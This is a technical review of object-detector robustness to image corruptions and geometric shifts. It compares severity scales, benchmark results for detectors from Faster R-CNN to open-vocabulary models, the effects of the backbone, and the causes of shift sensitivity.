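The five severities of a corruption are five settings of its own generator, such as five blur widths or five JPEG qualities. Nothing ties the third setting of one generator to the third setting of another. To measure how far apart they are, Becker and colleagues corrupted COCO images and compared them with the originals in three ways:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values. Adding 25.5 to every pixel gives 20 decibels (dB), and a value 10 dB lower means ten times the squared error.
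- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and is 1 for identical images. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so that higher means more damage.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their features. It is 0 for identical images.

These are some of their results for severity 3:

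| Corruption | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |

Based on PSNR, fog produces about 28 times the squared error of JPEG compression. Fog is the strongest corruption by PSNR and SSIM, but noise is the strongest by LPIPS.

Some severity scales don't rise steadily. Elastic distortion has a PSNR of 12.8 dB at severity 2 and 18.7 dB at severity 3, so the higher setting changes the pixels less. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, is slightly milder by PSNR at severity 2 than at severity 1. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that glass blur reduced the performance of nine vision-language models more at low severity than at high severity.

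Corruptions with the same name can also differ in strength at the same severity level. Becker and colleagues compared two generators called "Gaussian blur", one from the corruption benchmarks and one from research on image quality. Severity 1 of the benchmark version (27.5 dB) is about as strong as severity 3 of the image-quality version (27.4 dB). Severity 1 of the image-quality version leaves the image practically unchanged.

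Michaelis and colleagues had already found that adjusting all corruptions to the same measured strength wouldn't be enough, because detectors kept slightly more of their accuracy under corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). For example, fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves most outlines intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels but ruins fine detail. SSIM predicted accuracy only a little better, with a correlation of 0.48.

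Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that, at severity 3, left almost the same contrast in the image (0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust). YOLOv11, a fast detector from 2024, found 39% of the people in the smoke but 6% in the dust. The dust also had a brown tint and coarse grain, which a contrast measure doesn't capture. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for classifiers. Its six sensor faults were calibrated with PSNR and SSIM to resemble the ImageNet-C scale, but at severity 5 they were still often harsher than the standard corruptions.

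The same severity can also mean different things in different datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled motion blur with frame size, so at severity 3 the blur was 100 pixels long on their large images and 16 pixels long on their small ones. Most people in both datasets were between about 32 and 96 pixels in size, so the blur was longer than most of them in one dataset and much shorter in the other.

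The safest comparison is between two detectors on the same images, with the same corruption at the same severity. A tester needs physical units, such as those NHTSA requested from Tesla, to say which weather is worse. Vinaykumar and Kamasani give physical units for some corruptions. Their strongest smoke setting lets through about a quarter of the scene's light, and their strongest low-light setting cuts the exposure to 4.5% of the original.

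### Sorting 59 corruptions by cause and effect

Becker and colleagues also propose a system for classifying corruptions, because corruptions that look similar can have different causes. For example, poor focus, movement during the exposure and the camera's noise reduction can all blur an image. Motion blur depends on speed and shutter time, while noise reduction often smooths the whole frame evenly, so a detector that is robust to one may not be robust to the other.

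Their first axis is the cause, meaning the stage at which the damage arises:

- the environment, such as fog or rain
- the lens and sensor
- the processing that turns sensor data into a picture and compresses it
- the transfer of the data through cables and memory

Their second axis is the visible effect, with eleven categories: noise, blur, weather, compression, colour, illumination, geometry, resolution, occlusion, texture or contrast, and changes over time such as flicker. They form twelve groups from the combinations. Some assignments are conventions, because darkness in a photograph, for example, may come from the scene or the processing. "Causal" in their title refers only to where the damage originates, and they don't run experiments to establish causes.

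They applied the scheme in COCO-Degradation, a benchmark that combines 59 existing corruptions. Nineteen are the ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. Another 24 come from research on how people judge image quality. The other 16 imitate camera faults such as a damaged focus motor or a faulty data cable. These come from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who had scored twelve detectors on them in *systematic evaluation results*. Each corruption has five severities, so a full run covers 295 conditions and almost 1.5 million images.

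The main test used YOLOv10, a fast detector from 2024, and further runs covered YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. Accuracy generally fell as severity rose, though not evenly. At the same nominal severity, the ImageNet-C corruptions usually lowered AP more than the image-quality ones did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the two sets' different purposes, since the ImageNet-C corruptions are stress tests and the image-quality ones are meant to span differences that people notice. The camera faults sometimes made accuracy collapse abruptly, a pattern that the usual corruptions represent poorly. In Becker and colleagues' companion paper, all four detectors declined in a similar way on a mixture of corruptions.

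The reported image measurements cast some doubt on the comparison between families. Five of the 24 image-quality corruptions, including impulse noise and colour shift, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every severity, the value for images that are practically unchanged. If the detectors received the same images that were measured, these five didn't reduce accuracy simply because they barely changed the images. JPEG compression, in the same family, has a PSNR of 0.5 dB at severity 5, close to the 0 dB between a white image and a black one. Real JPEG compression doesn't degrade images that much, so a software error seems likely.

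The SSIM values may not be comparable between families either. At severity 5, the two versions of Gaussian blur are close in PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 dB) and LPIPS (0.54 and 0.49), but their 1 − SSIM values are 0.032 and 0.393. The other measures provide good support for the finding that severity numbers don't match. Checking the claim that one family is harder on detectors requires a rerun with working versions of all 24 image-quality corruptions.

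Becker and colleagues' software, imdeg, can replace the original severity numbers with levels based on measured strength. The user picks a measure such as SSIM, and the software selects the original setting closest to the requested strength. Becker and colleagues say these levels describe the image and don't predict how hard it will be for a detector. They also note that some detectors stay fairly stable up to severity 5 and then deteriorate sharply, so a detector may score well on the standard scale only because the scale ends too early.

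## How much accuracy do detectors lose under corruption, and what decides it?

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept between a third and three fifths of its clean score on corrupted images, depending on the dataset, when trained only on clean images. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, was a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Score | Clean | mPC | rPC |
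|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | averaged AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | averaged AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The PASCAL result looks better partly because AP50 counts some inaccurate boxes as correct. COCO and Cityscapes share a stricter metric, and the detector scored almost the same on their clean images, but corruption lowered its score far more on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in the Cityscapes street scenes.

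### Better backbones and better heads

A detector's head turns the features from the backbone into boxes and labels. Michaelis and colleagues tested several backbones with the same head and several heads with the same backbone. Some of these detectors have nearly equal clean scores, which makes it possible to separate robustness from general accuracy:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
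|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 with deformable convolutions | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56.1% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |

The two Cascade detectors get their accuracy on clean images from a more elaborate head. The two Faster R-CNN versions reach about the same clean accuracy with a better backbone, either a larger one or one whose filters adjust their shape to the image. On corrupted images, the Faster R-CNN versions score 2.3 and 2.7 points higher. A likely reason is that the head works only with the features it receives from the backbone, so it can't restore detail the backbone has lost.

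*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) supports this result with new baselines for five detectors that have different heads but the same ResNet-50 backbone. Their clean AP ranges from 36.3 to 41.1, but all five keep about 47% of it on corrupted COCO images. YOLOv8s, which has a different backbone, keeps 55%.

### Fog, noise and fine detail

The earlier comparison of fog and impulse noise showed that the size of the change in pixel values poorly predicts how much accuracy a detector loses. Detectors seem to depend more on fine local detail, which noise and blur destroy but a change in brightness mostly preserves. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* found that models trained on COCO coped better with changes in lighting than with noise and strong blur. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, reports the same pattern for models that return object outlines instead of boxes.

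However, fog is a mild corruption only while it leaves outlines visible. Michaelis and colleagues also tested their Cityscapes detector on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to the images. The fog lets through a fraction e^(−βd) of an object's light, where d is the object's distance in metres and β is the fog's density. AP fell from 36.4 without fog to 30.2 at β = 0.005, 25.1 at 0.01 and 18.7 at 0.02. At β = 0.02, 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera, and only 14% from one at 100 metres.

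Detectors lose even more accuracy on small, faint objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested YOLOv5m, an older fast detector, on images of drones in the air. Its AP50 fell from 95.6 to 4.8 in the heaviest fog, which removes most of the already low contrast between a drone and a plain sky. Earlier work with the same detector measured an AP50 of 47.9 in torrential rain and 21.9 under heavy motion blur.

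Weather labels on real photographs can be a poor guide to difficulty. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. It scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 on images labelled rainy, many of which showed only wet roads. On snowy images it scored 23.6. A version trained on daytime images dropped from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night.

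### Detectors that search for named objects

Faster R-CNN finds only the classes in its training set. An open-vocabulary detector receives the names of objects as text and searches the image for them, after pretraining on large collections of images with boxes or captions. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation*, tested nine versions of six such detectors on the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities:

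| Detector | COCO clean | COCO mPC | COCO rPC | Cityscapes clean | Cityscapes mPC | Cityscapes rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegionCLIP | 13.4 | 5.6 | 42.2% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 72.4% |
| PB-OVD | 16.2 | 7.9 | 49.0% | 7.6 | 4.7 | 62.6% |
| GLIP-T (A) | 43.0 | 25.3 | 58.7% | 28.4 | 18.9 | 66.7% |
| GLIP-T (B) | 44.9 | 27.8 | 62.0% | 25.2 | 17.6 | 70.0% |
| YOLO-World, medium | 42.2 | 27.4 | 64.9% | 22.3 | 16.7 | 75.0% |
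| YOLO-World, large | 45.7 | 28.5 | 62.3% | 25.9 | 18.8 | 72.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 48.5 | 32.3 | 66.7% | 30.6 | 21.1 | 68.9% |
| OV-DINO (A) | 52.4 | 34.6 | 66.0% | 32.5 | 22.5 | 69.4% |
| OV-DINO (B) | 53.5 | 35.8 | 67.0% | 34.9 | 24.8 | 70.9% |

For medium YOLO-World on COCO, Feng and colleagues print an rPC of 63.3%, but their own two scores give the 64.9% shown here.

The best of these detectors still lost a third of its COCO score under corruption, but detectors have improved substantially since 2019. OV-DINO (B) scores almost as high on corrupted COCO images as Faster R-CNN did on clean ones. On Cityscapes, its mPC is twice Faster R-CNN's (24.8 against 12.2), and higher clean accuracy can't explain that gain because its clean score is slightly lower (34.9 against 36.4).

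Part of it may come from the training data, since these detectors learned from far more varied images than Faster R-CNN, possibly including some with fog, noise or blur. Another complication in the Cityscapes comparison is that Faster R-CNN trained on that dataset, whereas the pretraining sets that Feng and colleagues list for these detectors don't include it. A detector that hasn't trained on Cityscapes may find mainly the large, clear objects, which are also the easiest to detect under corruption.

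rPC is misleading when AP is very low. RegionCLIP has the third-highest rPC on Cityscapes, but its AP there is only 3.2 on clean images.

### What *Robust Onion* tested

Feng and colleagues report averages over all corruptions, which say little about why one detector holds up better than another. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, looked for the cause by comparing more than 40 variants of six open-vocabulary detectors: RegionCLIP, GLIP, FIBER, MM-Grounding-DINO, GLEE and YOLO-World. They concentrated on three kinds of damage:

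- Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again. At severity s, the width and height shrink by a factor of 2ˢ, so a 640-pixel-wide image keeps only 80 pixels' worth of detail across at severity 3.
- Turbulence imitates the shimmer of hot air.
- Motion blur imitates movement during the exposure.

Turbulence and motion blur were chosen for their effects on the network's internal features. In GLIP, the features of cloudy and overcast driving photographs formed clusters separate from those of clear ones, and turbulence had a similar effect. Snow and rain produced little separation, as did motion blur. However, the driving photographs weren't matched with clear-weather versions of the same scenes, so differences in place or traffic may also have contributed to these patterns.

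Their measure, relative robustness, is rPC for a single condition. These are some of their COCO results for detectors with similar clean scores:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World v2 XL | YOLOv8 | 47.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| FIBER-B | Swin-B | 49.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
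| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GLEE-Pro, first training stage | EVA-02 | 50.8 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Swin and EVA-02 are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of the image. The YOLOv8 backbone is a convolutional network, which builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

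In these results, clean accuracy hardly predicts how well a detector handles pixelation. Across all its variants, YOLO-World kept 14 to 27% of its clean score, while GLEE-Pro kept 84 to 88%. The gap is much smaller for motion blur. YOLO-World also did reasonably well on Feng and colleagues' broader mix of corruptions, so its large loss under pixelation doesn't mean it is equally fragile under other corruptions.

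### How much the backbone explains

Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines robustness and that the rest of the detector contributes little. GLEE provides the cleanest comparison, because its developers trained the same design with three backbones. After the second training stage, relative robustness was as follows:

| GLEE version | Backbone | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
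|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | ResNet-50 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Plus | Swin-L | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Pro | EVA-02 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L helped under all three kinds of corruption. Replacing Swin-L with EVA-02 helped a great deal under pixelation but made little difference under the other two. Convolution alone can't explain YOLO-World's collapse, because GLEE-Lite also uses a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and kept about half its score under pixelation.

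Detectors that share a backbone also tend to have similar robustness. Under pixelation, five variants of GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and GLEE with Swin-L have a relative robustness between 0.67 and 0.71. A sixth, GLEE-Plus after its first training stage, reaches 0.82. Further training, which included COCO, raised its clean AP from 44.0 to 60.4 but its pixelated AP only from 36.2 to 41.9, so its relative robustness fell to 0.69. Training the whole detector can therefore change relative robustness as much as replacing the backbone can.

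Pathak and colleagues plotted the features of clean and corrupted images at several depths of the network to find where the damage arises. The two sets lay far apart in the early layers and overlapped more in the later ones. The overlap changed very little in the convolutional layers after the backbone, but increased in the stage that exchanges information between image scales and combines it with the text. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they suggest where the problem lies but don't measure how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy.

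Pathak and colleagues also argue that depth matters more than size. They rank the backbones from ResNet through Swin-T and Swin-B to Swin-L and EVA-02, with the last two about equal. Swin-L and EVA-02 both have 24 blocks, although EVA-02 has 303 million parameters and Swin-L has 195 million. They list Swin-B with 12 blocks, but the standard Swin-B has 24. This correction makes their ranking fit the depth explanation better, since Swin-B comes close to Swin-L. But it also means Swin-T, with 12 blocks, is both shallower and smaller than the other transformers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and size.

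### Does a larger detector lose less?

The two evaluations seem to contradict each other on model size. Feng and colleagues found "no straightforward relationship between model size and robustness". Pathak and colleagues found correlations between them on COCO of 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur, and slightly lower values on LVIS, which has the same kind of images and 1,203 classes.

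Feng and colleagues had little chance of finding an effect of model size. They cite different versions of three detectors, but only the medium and large versions of YOLO-World differ substantially in size. The two GLIP versions share a Swin-T backbone, and the two OV-DINO versions differ in their pretraining data. The large YOLO-World has a higher rPC than the medium one on PASCAL, but a lower rPC on COCO and Cityscapes.

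Pathak and colleagues also found little gain from the same increase in size. From medium to large YOLO-World, robustness rises from 0.21 to 0.22 under pixelation and from 0.57 to 0.60 under motion blur. Their strong correlation comes from comparing very different detectors, with about 65 to 476 million parameters. Many of the small ones have convolutional backbones and the largest have transformers, so size, depth and architecture change together.

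The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Replacing a small convolutional backbone with a large transformer is associated with a big gain, while using a somewhat larger version of the same convolutional detector brings little. A direct test of size would need one architecture in several sizes, all with the same depth and training data.

Studies also disagree about pretraining data. Feng and colleagues say that the scale of the data has a significant impact, whereas Pathak and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations with robustness, from 0.35 to 0.42 on COCO. GLIP-T (B) and (C) allow a more direct comparison because they have the same design, but (C) was also trained on images with detailed captions. Under pixelation, robustness was 0.55 for (C) and 0.50 for (B). The extra data helped in this case, but less than changing from Swin-T to Swin-L.

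### Small objects and crowded images

The loss also depends on object size. Pathak and colleagues found that pixelation reduced accuracy much less for objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than for those of up to 32 by 32. This makes sense because, at severity 3, a 32-pixel object keeps only four pixels' worth of detail in each direction, while a 96-pixel object keeps twelve.

Detectors were also very robust when an image contained a single object. Robustness began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. However, crowded images also tend to contain smaller objects, and the analysis doesn't fully separate the effect of number from that of size. In crowded images, the detectors sometimes drew one large box around several objects. Surprisingly, overlap between objects made hardly any difference.

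Among the COCO classes, parking meters, stop signs and toilets were the easiest to detect after pixelation. A class's robustness correlated with the average size of its objects (0.52), but hardly at all with how often the class appeared.

This can make a whole dataset look easy. ODinW-13, a collection of 13 small datasets, gave robustness scores of about 0.6 at severity 4, nearly twice those of COCO and LVIS. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, compared with 42% in COCO and 58% in LVIS, and half its images contain one object. A developer who tests on ODinW-13 and then uses the detector to find distant pedestrians would greatly overestimate its robustness.

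### Telling the detector about the damage

Open-vocabulary detectors take text as well as images, but mentioning low resolution in the text barely changed GLIP's robustness to pixelation. Pathak and colleagues had a language model rewrite each image caption in five ways that mentioned low resolution, then averaged the fused image and text features over the five versions. The detail in the training captions also mattered little. FIBER variants trained on short descriptions were about as robust as those trained on elaborate ones.

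Broader category names made more difference. When Pathak and colleagues replaced specific names with a parent category, such as "shellfish", robustness on the usable ODinW-13 datasets changed by an average of 0.14 under pixelation and 0.17 under turbulence. They call this small, but it is comparable to the gain from a better backbone. They have good evidence that text can't repair a damaged image, but it doesn't show that wording is unimportant. They didn't retrain a detector on captions that mention the damage, because no suitable dataset exists.

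### Repairing only the backbone

If the early layers of the backbone are the weak point, it should be possible to improve a detector without retraining the rest. Pathak and colleagues tried this with GLIP-T. They froze the whole detector and added a 32 by 32 grid of trainable values, resized to fit, to the features at each layer of the backbone. A small attention module passed information between the layers. The grids and attention module have 2.41 million trainable parameters, compared with 232 million for the full detector.

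They trained this version on BDD100K, which includes rain, snow and fog, and compared it with the original GLIP-T and with a version in which they retrained everything:

| Test images | Original | Everything retrained | Small additions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, all conditions (AP50) | 31.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| DAWN, real bad weather | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 21.4 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
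| Virtual KITTI 2, all conditions | 20.9 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| COCO, clean | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

The small additions matched full retraining on DAWN's real bad-weather images and did slightly better on Foggy Cityscapes. They also preserved much more of the detector's ability to find everyday objects, which full retraining almost eliminated.

But much of the gain may come from learning about traffic. The overall score on Virtual KITTI 2, a set of computer-generated driving scenes in several conditions, rose by 9 points with the small additions, but the scores in fog, overcast weather and rain rose by only 1.2 to 1.7 points. On DAWN, the score rose by 1.4 points on fog images and fell slightly on sand images. The method is an efficient way to adapt a detector to driving, but these results are weak evidence that it restores accuracy lost to bad weather.

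Results on two further datasets were also mixed. On WiderFace, which contains many blurred faces, the small additions raised AP from 12.0 to 13.2. On drone images from VisDrone, AP50 rose from 27.1 to 31.0 while the stricter averaged AP fell from 20.4 to 19.3, so the detector found more objects but placed its boxes less accurately.

### Tests from late 2026

Corruption tests tend to lag behind the release of new detectors. The Vinaykumar and Kamasani benchmark of November 2026 tested YOLOv11, which was released in 2024. On one of the benchmark's two datasets, YOLOv11 found 89.1% of the people in clean drone images, but at severity 3 it found 85.5% in simulated rain and none in low light. Water glare raised Faster R-CNN's false detections from 33 to 655, all of which a search team would have to check.

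Fog also remains difficult for small and medium versions of the same detector. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compared three sizes of YOLOv11. At each size, the model trained only on clean images had the lowest average score in fog and was most sensitive to fog density.

*Differences in Detection* (2026) tested Mask R-CNN with FAN, a backbone designed for robustness, and found that Gaussian noise at severity 3 still caused large accuracy losses. The detector also found some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones.

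The newest model family in these tests is SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025. *ActiveSAM* (2026) used it to label image regions by name and tested four corruptions at severity 5. Both methods built on SAM 3 stayed far ahead of two older methods built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These results are for regions rather than boxes. *ActiveSAM* was also well ahead of older methods on clean images, so the results don't show how much of the lead under corruption comes from robustness.

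A detector's confidence is of little use for detecting these losses. In tests by Becker and colleagues, RetinaNet's confidence separated clean from corrupted images with an AUROC of only 0.53 at severity 1, barely better than guessing, and 0.78 at severity 5. In badly corrupted images, a detector may return no boxes at all, so there are no low confidence scores to indicate a problem.

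## Why does moving, rotating or rescaling an image change what a detector finds?

Moving an image one pixel to the right destroys no detail, unlike adding noise or blur, so the detector should return the same boxes one pixel further to the right. In practice, boxes change size, change class or disappear.

### Why convolution follows a shift

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. For a single row of pixels f and a filter with weights k, the output at position x is

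(k ⋆ f)(x) = Σᵢ k(i) f(x + i)

A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so if the image moves one pixel to the right, the filter's sums also move one pixel to the right. This property is called shift equivariance, and activation functions that act on each value separately preserve it. Gerken and colleagues show that a network built only from these two kinds of layers is shift equivariant. They name max pooling as a common layer that breaks equivariance, and real detectors contain several other steps that also break it.

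### One object, one pixel

Suppose a photograph shows a car whose centre lies in pixel column 103. A second copy is shifted one pixel to the right, so the centre lies in column 104. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of a typical detector.

The first difference comes from downsampling. Detectors repeatedly shrink their feature maps to save computation and to let each filter cover more of the scene. Max pooling does this by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Here it reduces a row of eight pixels, in which a bright stripe on the car is two pixels wide, to four values:

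| Position of the stripe | Pixels | After max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Two pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

The one-pixel shift makes the stripe twice as wide in the output. Only the two-pixel shift gives an exact copy of the original pattern. Many backbones halve the feature map's width and height five times, so their output is guaranteed to shift exactly with the input only when the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels.

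Other layers shrink the map by computing only every second value. If the car stands in front of a fence with the pattern 0 1 0 1 0 1, the fence becomes either 0 0 0 or 1 1 1, depending on where the pattern starts. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when a pattern is too fine for the new grid and turns into a false coarse one. Blurring first helps because a weighted average of each pixel and its two neighbours (¼, ½, ¼) turns the whole fence into ½, so the starting point no longer matters.

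Next, the detector reports objects on a grid that is coarser than the image. CenterNet, which detects objects by their centres, has one output cell for every 4 by 4 block of pixels. Column 103 is the last column of one cell and column 104 is the first of the next, so a different cell now has to detect the car. During training, the same one-pixel shift would make the first cell a negative example and the second a positive one. RetinaNet's finest grid is coarser still, with cells 8 pixels wide.

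The edges of an image also affect what a detector finds. Filters at the edge need pixels from beyond it, and most networks fill these in with zeros. Filters can learn to recognise this border, and after many layers the information reaches the middle of the image. A network can then use an object's position in the image as a clue to its class. This often works, because the sky is usually at the top of a photograph and sofas stand on the floor, but it makes an object's features depend on where it is in the image.

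Finally, most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, then keep the one with the highest confidence and delete those that overlap it strongly. This is called non-maximum suppression (NMS). Suppose the car's true box measures 100 by 100 pixels, and two proposed boxes of the same size lie 20 and 35 pixels too far right. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.67 and 0.48. In the original image, their confidences are 0.61 and 0.60, so NMS keeps the better box. If the earlier steps change each confidence by 0.01, to 0.60 and 0.61, NMS keeps the worse box instead, which at an IoU threshold of 0.5 counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

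### The luckiest and unluckiest shifts

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured the combined effect of these steps on three detectors of the time. They placed each COCO validation image inside a slightly larger black frame and shifted it within the frame, so no part of the image was cut off. Each image could shift up to M pixels right and up to M pixels down, which gives (M + 1)² possible positions, or four when M is 1.

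Their measure, the AP variation, is the difference between the best and worst AP that the detector can reach when each image may have its own shift:

ΔAP = AP_best − AP_worst

Finding these two values exactly is impossible in practice. AP ranks the boxes from all images together, so the best shift for one image depends on the shifts of the others, and 5,000 images with four positions each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Manfredi and Wang used a greedy search. It starts with every image unshifted, tries all four positions for the first image, keeps the one with the highest AP on the whole dataset, and moves on to the next image. A second search keeps the lowest AP each time. One pass was enough, since further passes added less than 1% to the gap. A greedy search can miss combinations with a higher or lower AP, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

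A single pixel gave these results:

| Detector | AP50, unshifted | Worst AP50 | Best AP50 | Gap in AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors, so a one-pixel shift could reverse their ranking. In one image, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant or a cow depending on the shift.

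Manfredi and Wang also tested RetinaNet with larger shifts on 100 random images. The gap in AP50 between the best and worst positions grew from 6.2 for shifts of up to one pixel to 11.5 for up to three, 16.7 for up to seven and 21.5 for up to 15. This doesn't show that a 15-pixel shift is more harmful than a one-pixel shift, because they searched 256 positions per image at the largest range and only four at the smallest. The best and worst of 256 positions will be further apart than those of four even if distance makes no difference.

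The gap shows how much individual detections depend on chance. It doesn't measure the loss a user should expect, because the search uses the true boxes to pick the shifts. The unshifted score was roughly halfway between the extremes, so the effects of random shifts would mostly cancel out over a whole dataset. In a video from a moving camera, an object could still flicker in and out of the detector's output. A tracker should bridge these misses more easily than misses in fog, because the shift keeps changing.

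*Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) found that the output of detectors of text in photographs also varied significantly after shifts of only one or two pixels. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) proposes evaluating a detector across a range of shifts instead of relying on a single summary score, so that a tester can see where in the frame the detector fails.

### Remedies that helped a little

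Manfredi and Wang tried to remove the causes one at a time. Blurring the features before each downsampling step reduced Faster R-CNN's gap in AP50 from 6.4 to 4.6 and barely changed its ordinary accuracy. For RetinaNet, they report a drop from 5.1 to 3.4, but the worst and best scores they print (51.4 and 58.6) are 7.2 points apart, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. RetinaNet's gap in the stricter averaged AP shrank from 2.2 to 1.4, but its ordinary AP also fell, from 36.5 to 35.2.

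A finer output grid reduced the gap less. Adding layers to give CenterNet one output cell per pixel lowered its AP50 gap only from 8.1 to 7.6. The change also lowered its AP from 34.6 to 33.4 and required it to compute 16 times as many cells.

To test how much photographers' habits matter, Manfredi and Wang retrained the detectors on DOTA, a large set of aerial images in which objects have no typical place in the frame. The gaps were 4.8 for RetinaNet and 5.8 for the other two. CenterNet improved noticeably, but most of the sensitivity remained, so learned position biases can't be the main cause.

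CenterNet was the only one of the three trained with extensive augmentation, including random crops, yet it had the largest gap on COCO. Manfredi and Wang conclude that augmentation is not enough. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because CenterNet also has a different backbone and a simpler substitute for NMS.

Another approach makes use of the variation by running the detector on all four shifted copies and merging the boxes. This raised CenterNet's AP50 from 53.0 to 55.2 but took four times as much computation.

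### Are transformers less sensitive?

Vision transformers cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a vector. This is a form of downsampling with a much larger step than max pooling, and a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Most transformers also add a positional encoding, which gives the network each patch's position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies both the patching and the positional encoding as breaking shift equivariance.

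*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured the worst-case accuracy of several transformers under realistic shifts of up to six pixels and under shifts of a fraction of a pixel. A transformer redesigned to suppress aliasing consistently beat its unmodified version and three other designs, including Swin. The models were image classifiers, so the tests did not measure how shifts affect box positions.

Few studies have directly measured how moving, rotating or rescaling an image affects transformer detectors. Becker and colleagues tested RT-DETR on degraded image quality, not on a series of shifts or rotations. RT-DETR does not use NMS, which removes one source of sensitivity, but it still downsamples the image. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* left rotation and scaling out of its COCO tests, on the grounds that they have little relevance to real conditions in that dataset and could reduce image quality.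 That is reasonable for everyday photographs, but a robot's camera may well tilt or move closer to an object.

### Larger changes in aerial images

Aerial images provide better evidence, because aircraft and satellites photograph the same kinds of object from any direction and at various heights. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on DIOR, a dataset with 20 object classes. All eight have transformer backbones pretrained on aerial or satellite images and output rotated boxes. The benchmark supplies new ground-truth boxes for every geometric change, which avoids the labelling error that rotation causes with upright boxes.

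Each change has five severities. The shifts range from 15 to 35 pixels on images 800 pixels wide, the rotations from 30° to 90°, and the scaling from 0.9 to 0.5 times the original size. These are the average AP scores:

| Pretrained model | Backbone | Clean | Shifted | Rotated | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | ViT-L | 62.3 | 60.9 | 56.6 | 51.6 |
| ScaleMAE | ViT-L | 70.2 | 68.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
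| RVSA | ViT-B | 71.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| SatMAE++ | ViT-L | 65.2 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 48.5 |
| RemoteCLIP | ViT-B | 60.4 | 59.7 | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | ViT-L | 70.2 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 57.4 |
| GeoRSCLIP | ViT-B | 60.2 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 47.0 |
| GeoRSCLIP | ViT-L | 69.8 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 57.4 |

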